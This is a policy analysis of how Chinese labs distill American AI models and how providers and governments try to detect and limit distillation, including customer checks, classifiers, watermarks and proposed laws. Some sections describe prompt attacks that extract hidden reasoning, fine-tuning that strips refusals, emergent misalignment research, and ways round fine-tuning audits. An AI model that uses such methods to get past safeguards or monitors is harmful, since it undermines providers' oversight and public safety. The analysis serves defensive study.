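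The size of the campaigns is a poor guide to how much distillation matters, although the agencies infer from their "sheer scale" that it is central. Ten billion tokens would be less than a tenth of a percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, at 10,000 tokens each, would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, about a tenth of a typical pretraining set, though in agentic work the customer sends much of that text. Neither proportion shows how much of a model's ability came from distillation, because a model can gain a great deal from a small dataset and little from most of a large one.

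The published papers show beyond reasonable doubt that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have trained models on the outputs of American models. People at several leading Chinese labs very likely also got around American companies' restrictions, since OpenAI and Anthropic each described DeepSeek doing so. DeepSeek and Moonshot probably did this partly to train their models, given how hard it is to explain the requests for written-out reasoning otherwise. The evidence against Xiaomi and Z.AI depends more on Anthropic's word.

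How much distillation improved any Chinese model is unknown. To measure this, a lab would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results. The labs that could run this experiment have no reason to publish it. A large improvement would confirm Washington's accusation, and even if the answers made little difference, the labs would have to admit collecting them.

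## Detecting and limiting distillation through model APIs

American AI companies are working hard to stop distillation, but they don't know how much it helps the labs that do it. Their results so far suggest they can find large campaigns, in which thousands of accounts behave alike, without disturbing most other customers. Small campaigns are much harder to find, and Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 reasoning traces suggests that even a small one can be worth running.

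Distillation is hard to detect and limit mainly because each request a distiller sends can look ordinary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, concedes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that all the common distillation methods also have harmless uses. Some customers distill with permission. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. So a provider that detects distillation still has to work out who is doing it and why.

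### Checking who the customer is

Anthropic refuses customers in China and Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. In February 2026 it tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which fraudsters exploited most often. By September it could also demand proof of identity from customers who seemed to be reselling Claude or working from an unsupported country, and it banned those who didn't comply.

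A ban by region mainly stops people who don't hide where they are. Anthropic linked 5,380 accounts to one Moonshot operation, and most of them appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Identity checks are harder to evade than regional bans, but a passport doesn't show whom someone works for. These checks also fail when a distiller uses an API key stolen from a real customer. As in chip rental, a front company can get past ownership checks by hiding its parent. Anthropic says MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax.

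Providers could ask every customer for company records and the names of its owners, as banks do. But a student who wants to spend five dollars on an API would probably go elsewhere. The checks would also burden people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists and dissidents. Providers would also have to protect many identity documents.

Thorough customer checks make more sense if they are limited to customers who use a great deal or want the most capable models. Anthropic reported in September that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. That is encouraging, but a company can't vet millions of customers as carefully as a few selected partners.

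### Resellers and cloud marketplaces

Many customers reach a model through another company's cloud marketplace, app, or routing service (which offers models from several developers). These are normal businesses, but the model's developer often knows little about their users. The cloud company may know the customer better but has less reason to look for distillation. Anthropic found networks of fraudulent accounts spread across its own API and other companies' clouds, so no single company could easily see a whole network.

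Unauthorized resellers are a bigger problem. ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes a committee report that found Chinese users kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries after American labs tightened their controls. People had copied and modified two public software projects for such services about 11,000 times. Most of these people may only want a good model for their own work.

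Banning a lab's accounts also doesn't stop it from buying other people's saved conversations with Claude. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, did this.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required companies that resell direct access to its models to get its approval first. Companies that only build a model into their own app don't need approval. A provider could also make approved resellers assign each customer a fixed code and attach it to all of that customer's requests. The provider could then see, for example, that one customer had sent 200,000 similar requests, without learning the customer's name.

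### Limits on volume and classifiers

Rate limits cap how many requests an account can send. Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. With a limit of 100 a day, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to reach that volume. But the same limit would stop a programmer whose coding agent sends 500 requests a day. The Moonshot operation sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through its 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day each. Any limit low enough to affect it would have been too low for ordinary customers.

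Rate limits still help indirectly. A lab that needs more accounts also needs more payment cards and internet addresses, which give the provider more chances to link the accounts.

Classifiers are models that can be trained to flag probable extraction attempts. One classifier can check the question and another the answer before the customer sees it. Anthropic introduced a two-stage system on 12 October. The company said the amount of reasoning outsiders extracted through its own platform fell to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of the previous level, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report.

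Anthropic also said that the system wrongly blocked fewer than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. At that upper limit, a programmer who sends 500 requests a day would have one blocked every two days on average. Anthropic charges for blocked requests, which it acknowledges is a drawback.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even a detector that classifies nearly every account correctly can flag mostly innocent customers. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are distilling, about the number Anthropic reported in February. A detector that catches 95 percent of the distillers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 22,800 distillers and about 99,800 innocent customers.

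| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilling | 24,000 | 22,800 | 1,200 |
| Innocent | 9,976,000 | 99,760 | 9,876,240 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 122,560 | 9,877,440 |

Of the 122,560 flagged accounts, 22,800 (19 percent) are distilling. If the provider banned them all, it would ban more than four innocent customers for every distiller. Catching every distiller would barely change the percentage, because there are so few of them. Reducing the share of innocent accounts wrongly flagged from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 70 percent.

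Now suppose the provider first groups accounts that share payment details, internet addresses or unusual timing. To keep the calculation simple, assume every group has 100 accounts and distillers never share a group with innocent customers. That makes 240 distilling groups and 99,760 innocent ones. The provider acts only when the detector flags at least ten accounts in a group.

The detector flags about 95 accounts in a typical distilling group and only one in a typical innocent group. If its mistakes are independent, there is less than a 1 percent chance that any innocent group reaches ten flagged accounts. The provider would then catch nearly all the distillers, including the 1,200 that the detector missed individually, and ban almost nobody else.

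In practice, the detector's mistakes won't be independent. If a company uses Claude to grade essays, for example, the detector may wrongly flag all of its accounts. Suppose one innocent group in a thousand is like this. The provider would also flag about 100 innocent groups, containing 10,000 accounts, and 71 percent of all flagged accounts would be distilling. If all the detector's mistakes were concentrated in such groups, that share would fall back to 19 percent.

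Grouping accounts also makes human review practical. One person would need about 30 years to check 122,560 accounts at half an hour each, but about a year and a half to check 340 groups at a day each.

OpenAI already links accounts by their features and requests, then penalizes whole groups. 日本時事新聞 reports that this affects thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a large increase over the summer. If OpenAI banned 10,000 accounts in a week and was wrong about only 1 percent, it would cut off 100 innocent customers.

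Grouping linked accounts helps a provider respond when a lab replaces its accounts. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool. A provider that attributes both pools to the same organization can ban them together. However, some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a group of linked accounts may carry requests from a reseller's customers rather than from a single lab.

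### Hiding the reasoning

Providers can also make their models' answers less useful for training other models. OpenAI and Anthropic show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace, and people have tried to get the models to reveal the full trace. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such effort that began in early July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts.

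OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, suggests that extracting hidden reasoning from its models has become much harder. OpenAI had attacking models try to extract this reasoning, using only the information an outside customer would see and adapting their approach to the results. Their average success rate for reasoning from earlier questions was 54.0 percent against GPT-6 Astra with its original defenses and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

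The first pair of numbers overstates the improvement, because an attacker would now choose the second, easier target. Collecting 1,000 traces would once have taken about 1,850 attacks and would now take about 110,000, or 60 times as many. This is still a big improvement, especially since 110,000 attacks are much easier to notice. OpenAI ran the tests itself, though, and real attackers may find methods that its attacking models didn't.

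OpenAI also tested how much hiding the reasoning matters. It trained two copies of one model on programming and defensive security tasks done by a model as capable as Astra. One copy learned from the summaries that customers can see, and the other learned from the full reasoning. OpenAI then gave both light reinforcement learning. The table shows their scores, in percent, on two cybersecurity tests when allowed the most reasoning tokens.

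| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Full reasoning was clearly better here, but reinforcement learning raised scores more. The student trained on summaries sometimes scored higher than the one trained on full reasoning. When OpenAI limited the models to about 16,000 tokens, the summary-trained student scored 18.0 percent on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.6 percent for the other student. Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation less effective, but a lab with enough compute for its own reinforcement learning can recover part of the loss.

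This protection also causes problems for other customers. OpenAI now ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and Anthropic has introduced something similar. If a developer's program changes an earlier message, for instance to shorten the conversation, OpenAI's system discards the reasoning that came after it. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, or to use its own tool for shortening conversations.

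*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) raises the more serious objection that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them when an agent works by itself for a long time, because the reasoning is often the first sign that something is going wrong. A summary can leave out that sign. OpenAI could offer full traces to customers it has vetted, but thieves would then have more reason to target those customers.

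### Altered answers and watermarks

A provider can also change the text itself so that a student learns less from it. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University had the teacher choose each token a with a probability proportional to

exp(log p(a) / T + λ × Δ(a))

Here p(a) is the teacher model's normal probability for the token, and T is the temperature. Δ(a) estimates how much training on that token would harm a student model, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. When λ is zero, the teacher writes normally. As λ rises, it more often picks tokens that are still plausible but bad for a student. Students learned much less from the altered traces, but the teacher's own answers also got worse as λ increased.

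The provider doesn't know which model a distiller will train, so it has to estimate Δ using a stand-in for the student. It could apply the method only to suspicious accounts, but customers flagged by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing it, so they couldn't complain as they could about a refusal.

Watermarks can help prove distillation, though they don't prevent it. After each word, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half and makes the model slightly favor one half. Readers don't notice, but a student model trained on enough of the text picks up the same preference. Suppose an unmarked model chooses favored words 50 percent of the time, and a suspected student does so 51 percent of the time over 100,000 words. That is 1,000 more favored words than expected, while chance would typically produce a difference of about 158. If each word counts as an independent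 trial, the odds of getting such an excess by luck are less than one in a billion.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) showed that training on watermarked text can be detected with high confidence even when only 5 percent of the student model's training text carries the watermark. Code and mathematics, the subjects distillers want most, are harder to watermark because there are often few good choices for the next token. A student can also inherit the watermark from text that other people posted online, so a positive result doesn't show that its developer broke any rules. A watermark would be useful to sanctions officials as evidence alongside account records, but it wouldn't recover the answers a distiller had already collected.

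### Sharing signals between companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they share technical clues with other AI companies. Sharing makes sense because distillers can easily switch providers. Anthropic reports that Z.AI tried to distill the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's top model. Z.AI's employees explicitly chose these models because they thought their safeguards were weaker.

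American antitrust law gives competitors more freedom to exchange information about fraud than to agree on whom they will refuse to serve. Sharing an internet address that a known fraudster used is fairly safe, but a joint blacklist is riskier, especially if it includes startups that compete with the companies that wrote it. OpenAI recommends that developers agree on enforcement standards with their partners, but they would need careful legal advice to do so.

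A mistaken ban also does more damage when every company uses the same list, because the customer cannot switch to another company. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing technical signals but not their conclusions, so that each has to investigate for itself. They can also leave out personal details and the text of customers' requests, which other companies seldom need.

### The cost to other customers

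Two complaints on OpenAI's user forum show how a mistaken ban might happen. In *False "Distillation" claim on account with no response*, a company says it used OpenAI's models to write database reports and analyze marketing images. About a week before the ban, it had replaced its API key after noticing $100 of unexpected use. If someone had stolen the key and used it for distillation, OpenAI may have been right about the distillation but banned an innocent customer. The company opened a second account, which OpenAI banned for "recidivism". In *Account Banned for "Distillation"*, Yobelock describes building copywriting software and running over 100 automated tests on OpenAI's evaluation platform. Nobody has verified either story, but both customers say they couldn't get a useful reply. A provider that bans thousands of accounts a week needs a working appeals process.

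Researchers are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged because much of their work resembles distillation. Someone studying whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer has to ask for that reasoning thousands of times, with small changes to the question. Researchers building a new test may have the model grade thousands of answers. Providers could register such projects in advance, but researchers might then avoid work that would embarrass the provider that controls their access.

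The rules also affect competition. OpenAI's new terms forbid customers to use its models to create training data, grade answers or select data for a model meant to replace its own, even on somebody else's behalf. The ban covers Moonshot, but also an American startup with no connection to China. The large AI companies can distill their own best models, while a new competitor has to pay for human experts or use open-weight models.

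### Is it slowing Chinese labs?

The best evidence that these measures work outside the companies' own tests is a Reuters report of 26 November, carried by The Business Times. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. Two people familiar with the matter said it was behind schedule, and one of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.AI didn't immediately respond.

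This account comes from unnamed sources, and its explanation for the delay comes from only one person. A late developer may prefer to blame American companies, and other problems can delay a model that large. The delay was also still short. Z.AI had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards might account for a delay of about a month. The source attributed a possible further delay, into the first quarter of 2027 or later, to the remote-access rule. That same week, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on a smaller existing model.

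Moonshot's experience is similar. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same Reuters reporting, in which a person familiar with the company said that safeguards had slowed its work. Moonshot then began to distill models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases made them attractive substitutes. If this is right, OpenAI and Anthropic have made their own models harder to distill, but have partly shifted Moonshot's distillation to their competitors' models. How much the industry as a whole slows distillation depends heavily on how hard it is to copy the least protected good model.

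### What the law adds

Contract terms give a provider grounds to close an account, but they are much less useful for getting compensation from a Chinese lab that used a false name. Criminal indictments of people in China would also be difficult to enforce. The sanctions that Just Security prefers would therefore also cover resellers, executives and engineers.

Those tools have limits too. BIS put Z.AI, then usually called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernize China's military. Anthropic says Z.AI was running a distillation campaign against Claude in June 2026. The listing made American chips harder to get, but it didn't keep Z.AI away from American models. Blocking sanctions could do more by making foreign cloud companies and resellers choose between doing business with a Chinese lab and keeping access to the American financial system.

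The main bill on distillation is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of organizations that carry out distillation attacks. By late July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection, according to Sun Media's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, arguing in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* that it would buy time to develop American models safely. OpenAI also supports a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign distillers.

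Critics quoted by Sun Media say the bill relies too much on violations of providers' terms of service. Providers can change their terms whenever they like, so they would partly decide what the government punishes. The critics want the bill to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, to provide a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. These changes would weaken the bill little, because the campaigns Anthropic describes involved both fraud and extraction on a large scale.

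A second, less forceful bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter foreign distillation, Johnson (2026) reported in October in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Common guidance could help smaller providers that can't afford their own investigators, and might make it easier for companies to cooperate without breaking antitrust law.

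Congress could also require API providers to verify their customers' identities. The identity checks the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 were for services on which customers run software they choose, so they would probably have left out model APIs. A duty on every American provider would stop distillers from moving to the company with the weakest checks. But it would be expensive for small providers and hard to apply to open-weight models, which anyone in any country can host. A law that covered only the most capable closed models would avoid much of this cost.

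### The June withdrawal order

In June 2026 the government went further than any of these bills. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework for showing the government top models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

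The order is hard to reconcile with BIS's older view that letting a customer use hosted software isn't an export. It is also a blunt control, because withdrawing a model stops anyone from collecting more of its answers but also takes it away from every hospital, programmer and security team that relies on it. That might be tolerable for 19 days, but using withdrawal as a lasting defense against distillation would hurt American companies far more than it would hurt the distillers.

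The government could instead use the threat of withdrawal to set conditions for a release, such as stricter checks on customers or a delay before foreign companies get access. The Information reported that, in early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. If the framework already sets such conditions, API customers may face identity checks that Congress never voted on.

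## What customers can do with fine-tuning access

Some API customers can fine-tune a model as well as query it. OpenAI, Google and others fine-tune closed models on a customer's examples using their own servers, so they see the examples and keep the changed weights. A customer can also download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on rented chips, and then the only other party involved may be the company that owns the machines. The remote-access rule was not written with either arrangement in mind, and it is unclear whether a limit on large volumes of computing power can affect them.

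### How a provider fine-tunes a closed model

The customer first collects examples, each pairing a request with the answer the model should give. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The customer uploads them, picks a model and starts the training job, which takes minutes or hours. OpenAI then gives the customer a private name for the fine-tuned model, and the customer puts that name in later API requests.

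In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader that scores the model's attempts at a task. On Microsoft's service, the grader can be a short program that runs on Microsoft's machines without network access. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* also mentions a private preview of graders that run on the customer's server. Microsoft would see the scores from such a grader, but not necessarily how the customer calculated them.

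| Step | What the customer does | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Sends examples, or tasks and a grader | Every example, and any grader it runs itself |
| Training | Chooses a model and a few settings | The whole job and the changed weights |
| Testing | Waits for approval | The changed model's answers to test questions |
| Use | Sends requests to the private model | Requests and answers, within whatever privacy terms it has agreed to |

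The provider therefore sees much more than a company that rents out chips does. It can also inspect the training examples and the finished model before anyone uses them, which it can't do with ordinary API customers.

OpenAI's guide explains how to distill a larger model into a smaller one by saving GPT-4.1's answers and fine-tuning GPT-4.1 mini on them. OpenAI can safely encourage this because the smaller model stays on its servers.

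### Who offers it at the end of 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In May 2026 it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1 and its fine-tuned versions shut down on 14 January. OpenAI doesn't attribute the closure to misuse in its notice.

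| Company | Closed models that customers can fine-tune | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini | Recent users, until 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | The GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 | GPT-5 by invitation, GPT-4o for current customers |
| Google | Gemini models, including 3.5 Flash | Google Cloud customers |
| Amazon | Its own Nova models and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku | Amazon cloud customers |

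Microsoft extended support for fine-tuning GPT-4o in February (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash in its examples. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* includes only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024.

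None of these lists includes OpenAI's or Anthropic's best current model. A customer who wants to fine-tune something close to the frontier will usually do better with an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned most of what it knows. Further training can weaken the refusals without removing the knowledge. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning an OpenAI model on as few as 10 examples was enough to make it comply with harmful requests. The training cost less than $0.20, according to *Safety at One Shot* (2026). Providers therefore can't prevent this by requiring a minimum number of examples. Qi and colleagues also found that ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning could weaken safeguards somewhat, so a less safe model isn't proof that the customer intended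 harm.

In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including GPT-4o, on answers to programming requests, where the answers were code that contained security flaws. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that this didn't happen when the researchers used secure code or presented the flawed code as teaching material.

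Later experiments produced misaligned answers in other ways. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from zero to 40.7 percent. Steering the model's internal activity toward honesty while it wrote cut that share to between 20.8 and 24.2 percent, which is still far too high for a product.

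Researchers disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) describes several competing explanations. One is that the model already contains a misaligned persona, which the training strengthens. Another is that the model learns the intention implied by the examples, which would explain why flawed code for teaching did not cause misalignment. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence for the first explanation. In one small set of experiments, adding a single pattern of internal activity to a normal model made as many as half of its answers misaligned, and removing the pattern from a misaligned model ended the misalignment.

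Emergent misalignment makes a provider's checks harder. The damage can appear far from the subject of the training, and other researchers have produced it with data in which every example was innocuous, so a provider can't rule it out by reading the customer's file. Emergent misalignment isn't very useful to someone who wants help with a particular crime, though, since a generally hostile model isn't necessarily a good assistant.

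The effect also varies between questions, so a short test can miss it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the original model's internal activity on a test question helped to predict how well the fine-tuned model would behave on it. This might eventually help providers choose test questions.

### Screening, testing and vetting

Microsoft's published procedure combines the usual checks on fine-tuning. Before training, Microsoft screens the examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and rejects the job if it finds too much. After training, it holds simulated conversations with the new model and blocks the model if too many answers are harmful. Microsoft keeps only the verdict from these evaluations, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. This protects customers' data but leaves little evidence for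 a later investigation. OpenAI similarly sets a pass mark for each category of harm and tells the customer which categories the model failed.

The four categories that Microsoft lists poorly match the dangers that export controls are meant to reduce. A model that had become much more likely to help with a cyberattack could still pass a test for hate and self-harm.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) provides the best measurement of how well providers could detect harmful fine-tuning jobs. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 the training examples, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and had it rate each job's danger from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones, all run through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They chose harmful jobs that got past existing checks, so the results apply to careful attackers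 rather than typical ones. The table shows how often Claude caught a harmful job with the cutoff set to allow 1 percent false alarms.

| What the auditor could do | Harmful jobs caught (percent) |
|---|---|
| Question the two models | 1.4 |
| Run a standard set of harmful requests | 19.4 |
| Read the training examples | 23.1 |
| All of these, plus summaries, code and tests tailored to the examples | 56.2 |

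Testing a fine-tuned model without looking at the training examples works badly, because some of the harmful models behaved well until the auditor worked out from the examples how to test them.

The 56.2 percent detection rate is uncertain because the harmless jobs went through only 100 audits, so a 1 percent false alarm rate means one mistaken audit. When the auditor had every tool except the ability to run code, it detected 4.2 percent at that cutoff. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, the two versions performed almost identically, at 59.5 and 60.1 percent. The gap at 1 percent probably comes from a few harmless jobs that received very high scores. Some of those scores may have been fair, because the auditor also noticed accidental damage to safeguards.

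Even so, a detector of this quality would be more useful for screening fine-tuning jobs than for finding distillers. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month and 20 are harmful. The detector would catch about 11 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others, which a small team could review by hand. At the same error rate, screening millions of ordinary API accounts for distillers would produce tens of thousands of false flags.

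An attacker who is caught can try again from another account, though. If every audit had an independent 56.2 percent chance of catching the job, an attacker with three accounts would get at least one harmful model through 82 percent of the time. Vetting customers helps because it makes extra accounts harder to get. Microsoft's invitation list for GPT-5 is probably a bigger obstacle than an automated identity check, but nobody has published a comparison.

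Providers can also try to make the model harder to damage. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) argues for doing this before any customer gets access to the model, because a provider that discovers damage later may not know which examples caused it. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), some earlier defenses failed by the fifth pass through the training data, while the paper's own method held for 50 passes. New defenses usually perform well in the paper that introduces them, and an attacker who knows how one works may find a way past it.

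Restricting which models customers can fine-tune is the surest protection, but it also burdens honest customers more than other protections do. They lose a tool that hospitals, law firms and software companies use for ordinary work.

### Fine-tuning an open-weight model on rented chips

Customers don't need anyone's approval to fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Cloud companies offer this in two ways. In a managed service, the customer uploads examples and the cloud company runs the training. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen models and several models distilled from DeepSeek's R1. The customer can also rent machines and run the training directly, as Microsoft allows with Llama 4. The cloud company can screen the examples in a managed service, but on rented machines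 it may see little more than how many chips are busy.

The number of chips needed to fine-tune a model depends mostly on memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 671 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80. Two servers with eight H100s each can hold the model and leave room for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights.

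Suppose a customer rents those 16 chips for a week (604,800 seconds). A large model squeezed onto a few chips runs inefficiently, so assume 20 percent of peak speed, half the rate used earlier:

16 × 604,800 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations

By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the customer could train on

1.9 × 10²¹ ÷ (6 × 37 billion) ≈ 8.6 billion tokens

Renting 16 chips for about a week would cost about $5,400 at $2 per chip-hour. That is enough computing time to go twice through the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for its distilled models. The chips' combined TPP would be 16 × 15,832 = 253,312, or about 2 percent of the remote-access rule's threshold of 12,000,000.

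Adjusting every weight takes more memory, typically about 16 bytes per weight, or 10.7 terabytes in this case. That would fill the memory of 134 H100s, so a customer might rent 256 to leave some spare. Reinforcement learning on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 would take 147,000 chip-hours, or 875 chips running for a week.

| One-week job on DeepSeek-V3 | H100s | Share of the license threshold |
|---|---|---|
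| LoRA | 16 | 2 percent |
| Training every weight | 256 | 34 percent |
| Reinforcement learning as for R1 | 875 | 115 percent |

Only the last job exceeds the threshold, and a lab could stay under it by renting 757 chips for a little over eight days. Smaller jobs fall far below it. For example, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned their reasoning model on 16 H100s in 26 minutes.

The rule could still affect a small job indirectly. If BIS adds up the chips rented by all of a data center's Chinese customers, 47 of them could each rent 16 H100s, but a 48th would take the total over the limit. A data center that already serves ByteDance under a license might also refuse small Chinese customers because of the paperwork. But those customers could go to another data center, or use chips in China, where 16 H100s are not hard to find. The rule doesn't apply to customers based in countries like France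 or Brazil, even if their plans are dangerous.

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions, so missing a 16-chip job isn't really a defect. Lowering the threshold enough to catch one would mean licensing thousands of ordinary rentals. The abolished control on model weights wouldn't have helped either, because it covered only closed models, and a closed model that its provider fine-tunes stays on the provider's servers.

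### Who can control it

The provider can control the fine-tuning of its closed models, so a government can act through the provider. Officials could require independent tests of each provider's checks, or limit fine-tuning of the most capable models to vetted customers. *Surgery* (2026) points out that a provider hosts the changed model and may be legally liable for what it does, which gives the provider its own reason to cooperate. The provider can also delete the changed model, whereas a cloud company can't delete an open-weight model that a customer has copied elsewhere.

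For open-weight models, the most important decision is the developer's choice to publish the weights. Cloud companies can check the training examples customers submit to their managed fine-tuning services and refuse suspicious customers. Identity checks like those the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would cover small rentals that the remote-access rule misses, but they would identify only who rented the chips, not what the training was for.

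Strict checks on closed models may also send customers to open ones, where they can reuse their training examples. In February 2026, Amazon Web Services announced a service for fine-tuning open-weight models that works with programs written for OpenAI's. This makes switching easy for honest customers of the fine-tuning platform OpenAI is closing, but also for people whose examples OpenAI rejected. Checks on closed models matter most when those models are much more capable than anything a customer can download. For now, most of the closed models that customers can fine-tune are old, so a determined attacker has little reason to go through the checks.

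## What each route means for the spread of dangerous capabilities

A cloud company can refuse to rent chips to a customer, and an API provider can close an account, but neither can stop someone from using a model they have already downloaded. How much remote access controls improve safety therefore depends on who gains dangerous capabilities through each route and whether anyone then publishes the weights.

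### Two dangers and two kinds of user

Cyberattacks are the easier danger to study because researchers can safely test a model by letting it attack copies of real software. A capable model can find a flaw in a program, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in), and carry the attack from one machine to the next. Defenders can use the same ability to find the flaw first and fix it.

The other danger is help with biological or chemical weapons. Instructions for making a virus more harmful are much less useful to defenders than hacking skills are, and it is hard to test safely whether a novice could complete them. A weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill that a model can't supply. The main government tests of Chinese models in 2026 measured hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran some of them, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight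 Models on Cyber?* warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Concern about biology therefore rests more on argument than on published results for these models.

The effect of access also depends on whether the user is a rival state's laboratory or a small group. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the remote-access rule with states in mind, and it lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the military and intelligence uses of models trained on rented chips. The Chinese army already buys such models. Just Security cites Jamestown Foundation research documenting dozens of its contracts for systems built on DeepSeek. But a state already has weapons scientists and trained hackers, so a model mostly lets them work faster. A criminal or terrorist group may have neither, and could gain more from the same answers.

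### Who gains what

A large rented cluster helps a state's lab far more than it helps a small group. The lab can use it to train its own model, with whatever safeguards it likes. A small group couldn't train a leading model even if it had the chips, but it can rent enough of them to run someone else's. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. Five servers with eight H100s each can hold them. At $2 per chip-hour, the servers would cost about $13,000 a week, and their combined total processing performance (TPP) would be about 5 percent of the remote-access rule's threshold.

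Through an API, a small group can use a model it could never build, but only on the provider's terms. Some providers try much harder than others to prevent misuse.

Fine-tuning a closed model currently adds little danger, because most of the models available for fine-tuning are old and a rival lab has better ones. With distillation, the teacher model's filters stay on its provider's servers, so the student model has only the safeguards its own developer gives it.

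| Route | Gain for a rival state's lab | Gain for a small group | Do safeguards come with it? | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Large, since it can train its own models | Enough to run or adapt an open-weight model | No, the customer decides | Only future computing time |
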